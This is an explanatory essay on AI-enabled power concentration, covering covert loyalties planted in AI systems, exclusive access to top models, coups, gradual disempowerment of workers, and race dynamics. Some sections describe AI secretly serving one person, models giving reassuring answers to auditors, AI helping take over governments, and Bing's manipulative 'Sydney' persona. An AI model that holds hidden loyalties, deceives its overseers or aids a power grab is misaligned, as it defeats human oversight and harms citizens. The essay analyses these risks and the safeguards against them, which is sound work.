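An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but secretly serves somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign state. If governments and armies came to depend on such systems, whoever the systems secretly served could take control without holding any office.

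Researchers have already trained experimental models that conceal their aims. In 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. It is concerned that once AI does most AI research, fewer people will see how each model is made, and a compromised system might help build its successors.

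Detection methods should also improve, so it is unclear whether hiding a loyalty will become easier than finding one. But an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it inspects, and a fast takeoff would widen this gap.

### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group could become dangerous even if the government and army used no AI, provided the group's AI was far better than everyone else's. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. They have good reasons to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of their staff, but a chief executive or a head of state may be able to demand an exemption. If AI replaces the companies' researchers, very few people may know what the best system can do.

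These people could get superhuman advice on winning elections, exploiting gaps in a constitution or persuading others that resistance is hopeless. They might also gain military force by breaking into the army's automated systems or secretly developing their own weapons. Mass-producing weapons looks like the least plausible of these routes in the first months of a takeoff, because factories take time to build and are hard to hide, which would give the authorities some time to react. Subverting a constitution from within requires much less new equipment, and many leaders have done it before.

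The risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI staff openly obeyed him could use them to make later systems secretly loyal to him. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Power that moves without a coup

Some routes to control involve no moment at which anyone seizes anything. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* considers wealth and control of information alongside power grabs, and expects each to make the others easier. (Citizens could also lose bargaining power gradually as their labour becomes less valuable.)

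In the profile's invented example, a company called Apex AI reaches an intelligence explosion in 2029, with competitors close behind. Fearing China, the American government puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives' AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see, so the executives don't need to take over openly, though they could.

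Elections and court rulings would help little here, because each decision would look normal and the evidence of manipulation would be too subtle for weaker models to find. But the scenario requires everyone on the council to accept one supplier's advice for years, and rival companies and suspicious officials would have good reason to question that advice.

A group that seized one government would still be far from controlling the world. No country produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. To go further, the group would need its country to dominate others, using the same routes and facing the same obstacles as any country with a lead in AI.

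### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific recent estimate of this risk. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both assumptions holding would multiply the two figures and get about 14%.

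Heads of government play a part in most of that 23%. Two routes contribute the most to it. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, an elected leader joins forces with a top AI developer. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. In nonplus's view, this figure is fairly low mainly because a government would probably notice a company's growing power and could step in.

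These are one author's judgements, given with wide ranges. They come from a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates for narrower questions, so the model can be used to check whether the author's beliefs are consistent, but not whether they are true. Other researchers disagree even about the order, and some worry more about company heads than about heads of state, according to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*.

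Guarding against the two largest routes also requires opposite policies. Democracies could reduce the risk from the first by moving faster than autocracies and pooling their chips, talent and security under government direction. That would bring a president and the leading developers closer together, which is how the second route begins. So the entente strategy could lower the first risk while raising the second, and nobody has good evidence about which effect would be greater.

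Forethought's *AGI and World Government* weakly favours having a government lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence, because nobody designed or tested corporate governance for handling political power. A private project might align its AI to the chief executive, which would probably lead to autocracy. If it aligned the AI to the company's formal procedures instead, the chief executive might still outwit the board or collude with it. The paper could be right even if heads of government are the larger danger today, since company leaders are judged less dangerous partly because governments can restrain them. But the argument for government leadership is strongest where courts and legislatures can restrain the government too.

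### Whether rivals and governments could resist

A would-be dictator is unlikely to be the only person with good AI. Opposition parties, courts, newspapers and rival companies would have it too, and their systems could look for suspicious orders, expose lies and defend computers. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which cheap AI helps citizens check politicians' claims against evidence and their past statements. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong commercial competition could spread capability, and that an intelligence explosion might never happen or might end quickly.

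Forethought agrees that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had access to these capabilities. But it warns that several equally capable companies would not remove the danger, because an official can abuse an office, or an executive a company, without being ahead of every rival. An opposition party with an excellent AI adviser may still be unable to stop a robot army that obeys only the president. Competing AI systems therefore protect better against one group having exclusive access than against AI workforces loyal to one leader.

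A fast takeoff could also help a small group seize power by widening its lead over rivals. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes a scenario in which the leading company begins only a few months ahead, but a rapid feedback loop in AI research leaves every other system too weak to defend against its AI. Cotra writes that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." Police, auditors and soldiers would then depend on the company for protection from its own product.

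A government could stop an overambitious company, but only if it noticed the danger while its police, courts and army still gave it an advantage. Today it could seize a data centre within hours, though it may hesitate if its own security depends on the company. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* applies the same reasoning to public projects, arguing that it is unclear who could stop the head of a government's superintelligence programme from seizing power.

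This argument depends on superintelligence being able to defeat any opposition, which is a strong assumption about the first weeks. The programme head would still need weapons or other people's obedience, and a president who acted early could cut off the programme's electricity. The programme head's chances improve the longer he goes undetected and the more of the army runs on his software.

Governments may also take over the leading companies. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and expects it to give the executive branch great control over what the models are trained to value. Nationalisation would reduce the risk from a company acting alone by transferring much of its power to a president.

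### Seizing power to stop somebody else

People may seize control because they fear someone worse is about to. In another of Forethought's scenarios, Dr. Nathan Reeves, the head of a centralised American project, worries, as many people would, that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. He secretly makes future AI systems loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves takes over the government and promises something more rational.

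Suppose a leader rates shared power at 100, ruling alone at 70 and living under a rival at 0. She would prefer to share. If she expects her own attempt to succeed, waiting is worth less to her than acting as soon as she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a rival will move first. Her rival may reason in the same way about her, and signs that either is preparing will raise the other's estimate. (If her attempt might fail, the threshold rises.)

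Similarly, a government that fears a company could stage a coup might bring all advanced AI into one national project, but this would give a few officials the exclusive access it feared. Forethought advises avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and building protections against coups into any centralised project.

Such protections can make restraint rational. If good safeguards cut the leader's estimate of the chance that a rival takes over from 40% to 10%, the value of waiting rises from 60 to 90, and she no longer has a reason to act. They also make it harder to justify ambition as self-defence.

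### AI that follows the law

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, designers could make it able to refuse orders, as those people can. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a project's security or insert hidden loyalties. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* also favours systems that follow the law over those that simply follow their operator, and calls for several people to authorise important actions.

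Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, adopts a version of this idea. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. Claude should therefore refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is done openly or depends on concealment.

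This is a valuable commitment, but Anthropic writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and can revise it. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic has said some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A written rule also cannot guarantee that a model will follow it under pressure, or that nobody has secretly trained a different model.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies decide whether and how to use such advice. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, and he suggested oversight by a group of elected governments. That would spread control more widely, but he expects it to take years.

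Following the law is also difficult for an AI system. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim to be acting legally, and the system may not know enough to tell which is right. Some steps towards a coup may be legal, and a leader with a compliant legislature can legalise others. An army could not use an AI that refused orders too readily, but an AI that accepted every official assurance of legality would provide no safeguard. Soldiers already judge whether their orders are lawful, but commanders may be unwilling to let a machine do the same.

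Contracts between developers and governments can impose further limits that a government cannot change on its own, but the government can threaten the developer or turn to another one. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* treats the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on military use of Claude as a warning shot.

### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

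Forethought wants auditors looking for hidden loyalties to see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its history. Questioning the model isn't enough, because a disloyal model would give reassuring answers. Companies have commercial and security reasons to refuse this access. Even METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic with much of the best evidence removed. Forethought's fallback is to give internal teams fuller access than outsiders get, but those teams work for the executives who pose the greatest risk.

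Companies can also record how people use AI and review the records for signs of a plot. This helps because a single request often looks innocent. Lobbying is legal, for example, and somebody searching for a software flaw may want to repair it. A pattern may become visible only over many sessions, and only if the reviewers know what the user's job is. The monitoring must also cover senior people, because they are the most important to catch.

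Sharing access to advanced AI addresses the danger that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Forethought suggests giving the public access to AI's general reasoning and strategic abilities, or at least giving it to auditors, legislators and many people inside the project. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally. She also wants models to obey the law rather than the company, and a third party to verify that both requirements are met.

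But a rule that lets anyone buy a model does not give everyone the same amount of it. If a company uses 100,000 times as much computing power as an opposition party, it can run roughly 100,000 times as many copies. Shared access also spreads any dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, unless the company can restrict that capability separately. Cotra notes that keeping several companies level also makes the race tighter, which leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

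Using several suppliers should make it harder for one person to control a whole army through hidden loyalties. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole force is compromised. With four equal suppliers, the chance that at least half the force is compromised falls to about 1.4%, but the chance that at least a quarter is compromised rises to about 19%. Whether this is safer depends on whether the loyal systems are ready to intervene, because a few battalions have been enough to seize power when everyone else stood aside.

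The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If all four used the same company's AI to design their systems, one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect them all. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* suggests building AI systems with different allegiances so that they check one another, as James Madison wanted ambition to counteract ambition in the American constitution. That could prevent a coup, but it could also leave rival factions with their own armies.

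### Who can make the safeguards last

A leader who wants to seize power will try to remove whatever stands in the way. Forethought accepts this, but thinks many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. It also thinks today's leaders have reason to support strong safeguards, because none of them knows who will later be able to seize power. This second argument weakens once somebody is clearly ahead, which favours agreeing the rules early.

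So far American AI companies mostly supervise themselves. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. A board might restrain an executive who acted against its wishes, but would be a poor check on a company and a president acting together.

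The November elections made legislation more likely. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports signs of large majorities for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring the companies to report incidents to Congress. Both measures would help legislators learn of a plot before it succeeded. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. A bill that Trump opposed would therefore need many Republican votes. Any law to limit a president's personal control over military AI would face the same obstacle.

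## What happens to workers and citizens when their labour is not needed

People can lose power without a coup. Employers bargain with workers because they need their labour, and governments bargain with citizens because they need taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI and robots supplied all of this more cheaply, employers and governments would no longer need people for it, even if voting and property laws stayed the same.

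*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, choose what to buy and campaign for change, but also because these systems could not work without people. On this account, people could lose influence as AI replaces their labour, even without a sudden jump in capability or an AI system that disobeys anyone. A fast takeoff would mainly leave people less time to protect themselves while their labour still gave them leverage.

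### How people could lose influence without anyone intending it

About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Wages give people money to spend, and firms decide what to produce based on what people buy. Firms would start to replace workers because AI is cheap to copy, works all day and requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, making human workers even less competitive.

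Wages might rise at first, because the remaining human tasks would become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

As wages fell, firms would earn less from households and more from whoever still had money. People might remain richer than today while their share of spending shrank towards zero. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people could no longer afford necessities.

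Governments would have similar reasons to automate, since AI officials would be cheap and a country that kept human ones might fall behind its rivals. Suppose 80% of a state's revenue comes from labour. If half the workforce strikes and pays no tax, the state loses 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If only 5% comes from labour, it loses 2.5%. A government that could meet the strikers' demands for 10% of revenue over the same period would save money by doing so in the first case but not in the second. Strikes today can also stop trains and close hospitals, but automation would remove that leverage too.

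Culture, too, has always needed people to pass it on, so a belief that destroyed every community that adopted it would tend to disappear. AI can already write stories and recommend them to people. If AI systems also became a large part of the audience, ideas could spread even if they harmed the people who encountered them.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes acted as a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce the same behaviour even in other companies' models. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so the example doesn't show that a culture could do without people.

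Kulveit and colleagues argue that the market, the state and public opinion can influence each other for harm as easily as for good, so workers cannot count on the state to protect them from the market, or on public opinion to restrain the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes, and companies that grew rich from AI could do the same.

Protecting people in one way can also make them vulnerable in another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, those people depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If it regulates AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains more control over what they hear. If citizens get more direct power over the government, whoever shapes their opinions becomes more powerful.

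This result can come about without anyone wanting it, through decisions that may each be sensible on their own. A manager replaces staff to keep a firm in business, a minister automates an office to save money, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A war or financial crisis could interrupt that progress and give people time to respond, but it could also make governments automate faster.

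Kulveit and colleagues' account is more convincing about workers losing influence to owners than about owners losing it to AI. They think AI would act too quickly, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee. But an owner whose AI obeys can still tell it to stop, even if stopping costs money. AI systems could take control without disobeying only if nearly all owners kept putting competition ahead of their other interests.

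### Garfinkel's argument that democracy may not last

Ben Garfinkel, who worked with Dafoe on the offence-defence balance, applied similar reasoning to democracy in "Is Democracy a Fad?" (2021). States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Two hundred years is not long for a social trend. Democracy in ancient Greece and the wave of witch-hunting in early modern Europe each lasted about that long.

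Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. In farming societies, elites owned land, which a popular government could easily divide among the poor. Industrial elites had less to fear, because a car factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also gained from some policies that voters wanted, such as schools that trained their workers.

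Refusing democracy also became more dangerous, because workers in cities could gather in large crowds, governments needed mass armies, and unrest could disrupt long supply chains. On this account, elites accepted democracy partly because resisting it had become worse for them.

Full automation could reverse both changes. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing, and machines might suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. People living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for radical redistribution, and educating them would no longer make anyone else richer. Garfinkel suggests that democracy may belong to a short period between industrialisation and widespread automation.

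He puts the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that people and states still exist. This seems too confident. Some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer than two centuries, and nobody has counted how often such trends reverse. Economic conditions don't explain everything either, since India became a democracy when most of its people were poor farmers. His argument about incentives is stronger than his argument from the length of the trend. Von Knebel (2026), in the more recent *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that the conditions behind modern democracy may not hold, which would speed up a decline already visible.

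### Whether AI wealth would work like oil wealth

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government funded by oil gains little revenue by educating its people or helping them start businesses. Many such countries have stayed poor and badly governed, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that get their income from AI to neglect people for the same reason. They think the effect could be stronger, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

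They also suggest detecting it by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies to anything like that extent, their governments would have much less financial reason to care whether citizens could work.

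However, oil has affected countries very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine cite attributes generous welfare in places like Oman partly to rulers' fear of revolt. AI policing could remove this fear, which would give rulers less reason to provide welfare.

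Resource-rich democracies are more encouraging. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Botswana, which depends heavily on diamonds, has held regular elections since 1966, and its voters removed the governing party in 2024. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil, but later lost its democracy.

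A model described by Princeton University fits this mixed record. In the model, regions with more education and social trust before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse, but an outside shock can push a diversified region into dependence on resources, and the region may stay dependent after conditions improve. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for anyone to credit Norway's success to good institutions alone.

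Norway shows that a democracy can manage an oil windfall, but not that it can survive when nobody needs its citizens' work. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still staff the country's hospitals, army and courts. Qatar may be a closer comparison, because foreigners do most of the work there. Its citizens are rich and receive generous benefits, but they can't vote out their ruler.

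### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some evidence from China suggests that AI can reduce a government's dependence on people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They identified about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies, and compared purchases in each prefecture (a district below a province) before and after unrest.

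Local police in China bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in the country that day. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

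The technology also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so wealth or modernity is a less likely explanation. Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and more of those they hired went into skilled desk jobs. This is a small version of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, since the state gained control while needing fewer people to exercise it.

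The companies benefited too. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent high unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software products, including commercial ones. Firms with such contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression can therefore help fund technology that makes further repression easier.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Facial recognition identifies protesters, but human officers still have to arrest them. The study measures local unrest over a few years, so it does not show that AI can keep a government in power permanently. However, its data end in 2020, and AI can now do much more than recognise faces.

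### Who earns the income once machines do the work

Citizens might do well without wages if they owned the machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, examines what would happen if most citizens did not. It starts from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns on their investments.

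Piketty's critics replied that this process corrects itself. As the rich accumulate machines, each additional machine earns less, because a worker with one pair of hands has little use for a second hammer. Meanwhile, workers become more valuable and their wages rise. Trammell and Patel think the critics were right about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that machines in the American economy do not easily replace labour.

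If robots can operate the hammers, however, owners can keep adding robots and hammers without running short of workers. The share of income going to owners approaches 100%, and the owners who save the largest share of their income grow richer relative to everyone else. Suppose one family has 100 times as much capital as another, both earn 10% a year on it, and neither earns wages. The richer family saves 80% of its income and the poorer one saves 20%, so their capital grows by 8% and 2% a year. After 50 years the richer family has about 1,740 times as much.

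The critics' argument could still apply to the future if some important work continued to need people. Even a small set of such tasks might become so valuable that labour's share of income rose, because human work would be scarce while everything else became cheap. Perhaps people will always want human judges, nurses or teachers. Drago and Laine reply that people would still need money to pay a human teacher, and that governments may stop funding schools if education no longer brings them revenue. This reply is weaker if people receive enough money from other sources to pay the teacher. The disagreement is therefore partly about what machines will be able to do and who will have money to spend.

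### Who owns the gains now

Wealth is already much more unequal than income. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which isn't used to build or run AI.

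Investors in private companies may do best, because many firms grow fastest before the public can buy their shares. The portion of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue, since outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology.

Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 partly fits this account. It raised more than $107 billion, a record, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $26 billion of this came from a private sale to other companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, most of which already profit from supplying chips or computing power for AI. The seven co-founders together own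 about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

Ordinary savers can now buy shares in Anthropic, and index funds, which hold many people's pensions, may buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. But the offer covered only about 5% of the company, so these funds would own less than 2% of it. Anthropic was also already worth about $1.5 trillion when the public could first invest. Still, SpaceX listed in June and OpenAI may follow in 2027, so the leading AI companies are not staying private indefinitely.

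These fortunes are also uncertain, because a share price reflects what buyers expect AI to earn, and they may be wrong. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has yet to issue. Earlier in November, some investors had considered a valuation of $1.1 trillion.

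### Whether votes, transfers and shared ownership would protect people

People could still vote after losing their jobs, and pensioners show that votes can be enough to secure an income. Most pensioners no longer work and could not usefully strike, yet democracies pay them large sums. Votes evidently still matter to AI companies too. Hostility to data centres arguably helped the Democrats in the American elections of November 2026, as Khaleej Times notes, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) lists a possible regulatory crackdown by the new Congress among investors' worries.

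Today's pensioners and voters live in countries that still need workers and soldiers, many of whom are their relatives or share their interests. A government that cancelled an election would risk strikes and mutiny. Nobody has tested whether elections would survive without that threat.

Trammell and Patel reply to Garfinkel that people might keep power through their ability to cause damage, even when the economy no longer needs them. They hope society could find a way to spread enough of this ability for people to demand a say without endangering everyone. This seems hard to do, because a weapon strong enough to frighten a government with an automated army would probably also be dangerous in the hands of a single angry person, and the government would have a strong reason to take it away.

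Transfers should become cheap. If output grew tenfold and the government shared out 5% of it equally, everyone would receive half of today's average output per person. If output grew 100-fold, they would receive five times today's average. Even fairly selfish rulers might pay that to keep the peace. Redistribution would also do less harm, because the work that high taxes discourage would no longer be needed. But recipients would depend on the payments continuing, and equal payments would not stop the largest fortunes from growing.

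Shared ownership gives people a stronger claim than an allowance does, because taking away property usually requires a more visible change in the law. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, larger taxes on big inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They would also make it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing firms to list on the stock market. A public fund like Norway's could buy shares on everyone's behalf, though citizens would then rely on the government to manage it honestly.

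A meaningful public stake would have to cover much of the economy. If Anthropic's founders gave their entire 10% to the American public, each person would get only about $440 at the offer price. Such a stake would be easier to arrange before AI wealth became concentrated, while workers could still strike for it.

Capital can also move abroad. If a country raises its tax on capital and investors put all their new money in a rival country, Trammell and Patel estimate that the rival will have twice as much capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. A fast takeoff would therefore make it harder for any one country to tax capital heavily, just as such taxes became more important. An agreement between countries could prevent this, but a country that refused to join might soon grow too large for the others to punish.

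People outside the leading countries have the least protection. Poor countries have often caught up by combining cheap labour with foreign machines, but this stops working if labour has little value. The political scientist Carles Boix warns that AI could bring factories back to rich countries and weaken the economic conditions that support democracy elsewhere. A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to an American robot has no vote in the United States and probably owns no shares there. Even if American voters secured generous payments for themselves, they would have little self-interested reason to include her.

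## How racing and power change actors with good intentions

A developer that set out to be careful may drop precautions because it is racing rivals that have none. Winning may cause a leader who planned to share power to find reasons to keep it.

### A race in which every team becomes reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can make every team reckless even though none wants a disaster. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each gives up some safety for speed. The fastest team wins, and the safety level it chose determines the chance of disaster for everyone.

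The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ (mu). A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

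Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader must therefore lower its safety to 0.3, which equals its advantage in capability, so that the follower can't gain by undercutting it. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the follower would get some value from the leader's success, so the leader could keep its safety at 0.6 and the chance of disaster would be 40%. In general, the leader's safety is Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its advantage over the runner-up and e is enmity.

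If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team has to decide based on averages. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 1, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth *s* to it. The cut also lowers its chance of success by one point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* is 0.5. The general solution is *s* = µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

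Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When five teams compete without knowing any team's capability, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it expects to lose less by being reckless. When teams know one another's capabilities, adding more teams makes the top two likely to be closer in capability. The effect reverses if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With µ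 at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

Knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to respond. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links recklessness to being behind.

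In this model, a team that wants everyone to flourish will have low enmity towards its rivals if it trusts them. If it expects them to set up a dictatorship, its enmity will be high, and it may take enormous risks because it cares so much about the outcome.

### What the result depends on

The model assumes that safety only slows a team down. A reader in an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, suggests that developers would want some safety anyway, because an AI has to behave well to be useful. That is true of everyday reliability, but customers may not notice whether a company has guarded against a rare catastrophe, and such safeguards can be expensive. After OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, the extra checks added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity they covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run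 on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the opposite in its race model, where unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk alone. Loss of control over a superintelligence would be closer to the first case, and a product that leaks its customers' data closer to the second. A developer has much more reason to be careful if the harm falls mainly on itself.

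The teams choose once, at the same moment, so they cannot respond to one another's restraint as governments and companies can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Like Tegmark, it objects that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, so an actor that considers this effect may find racing against its own interest.

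The result about knowledge may also fail in a longer race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and restraint is harder to sustain when the firms' capabilities are hidden. This is plausible because each firm needs to see that the other has slowed down too. A one-time race has no agreement to check, so information is useful mainly for deciding when to gamble.

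### OpenAI and the fear of somebody else's dictatorship

OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared what Google's laboratory DeepMind might do with artificial general intelligence. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He gave the organisation's goal as making the future good and avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. Sutskever shared the worry, but objected that the company structure then under discussion could let Musk do the same. He also questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit.)

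The founders' fear counts as high enmity in the model, and they responded by adding another team. They tried to limit the danger by promising in a 2018 charter that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend something similar, because merging teams reduces both the number of teams and the hostility between them. OpenAI has not joined any of its rivals under this promise.

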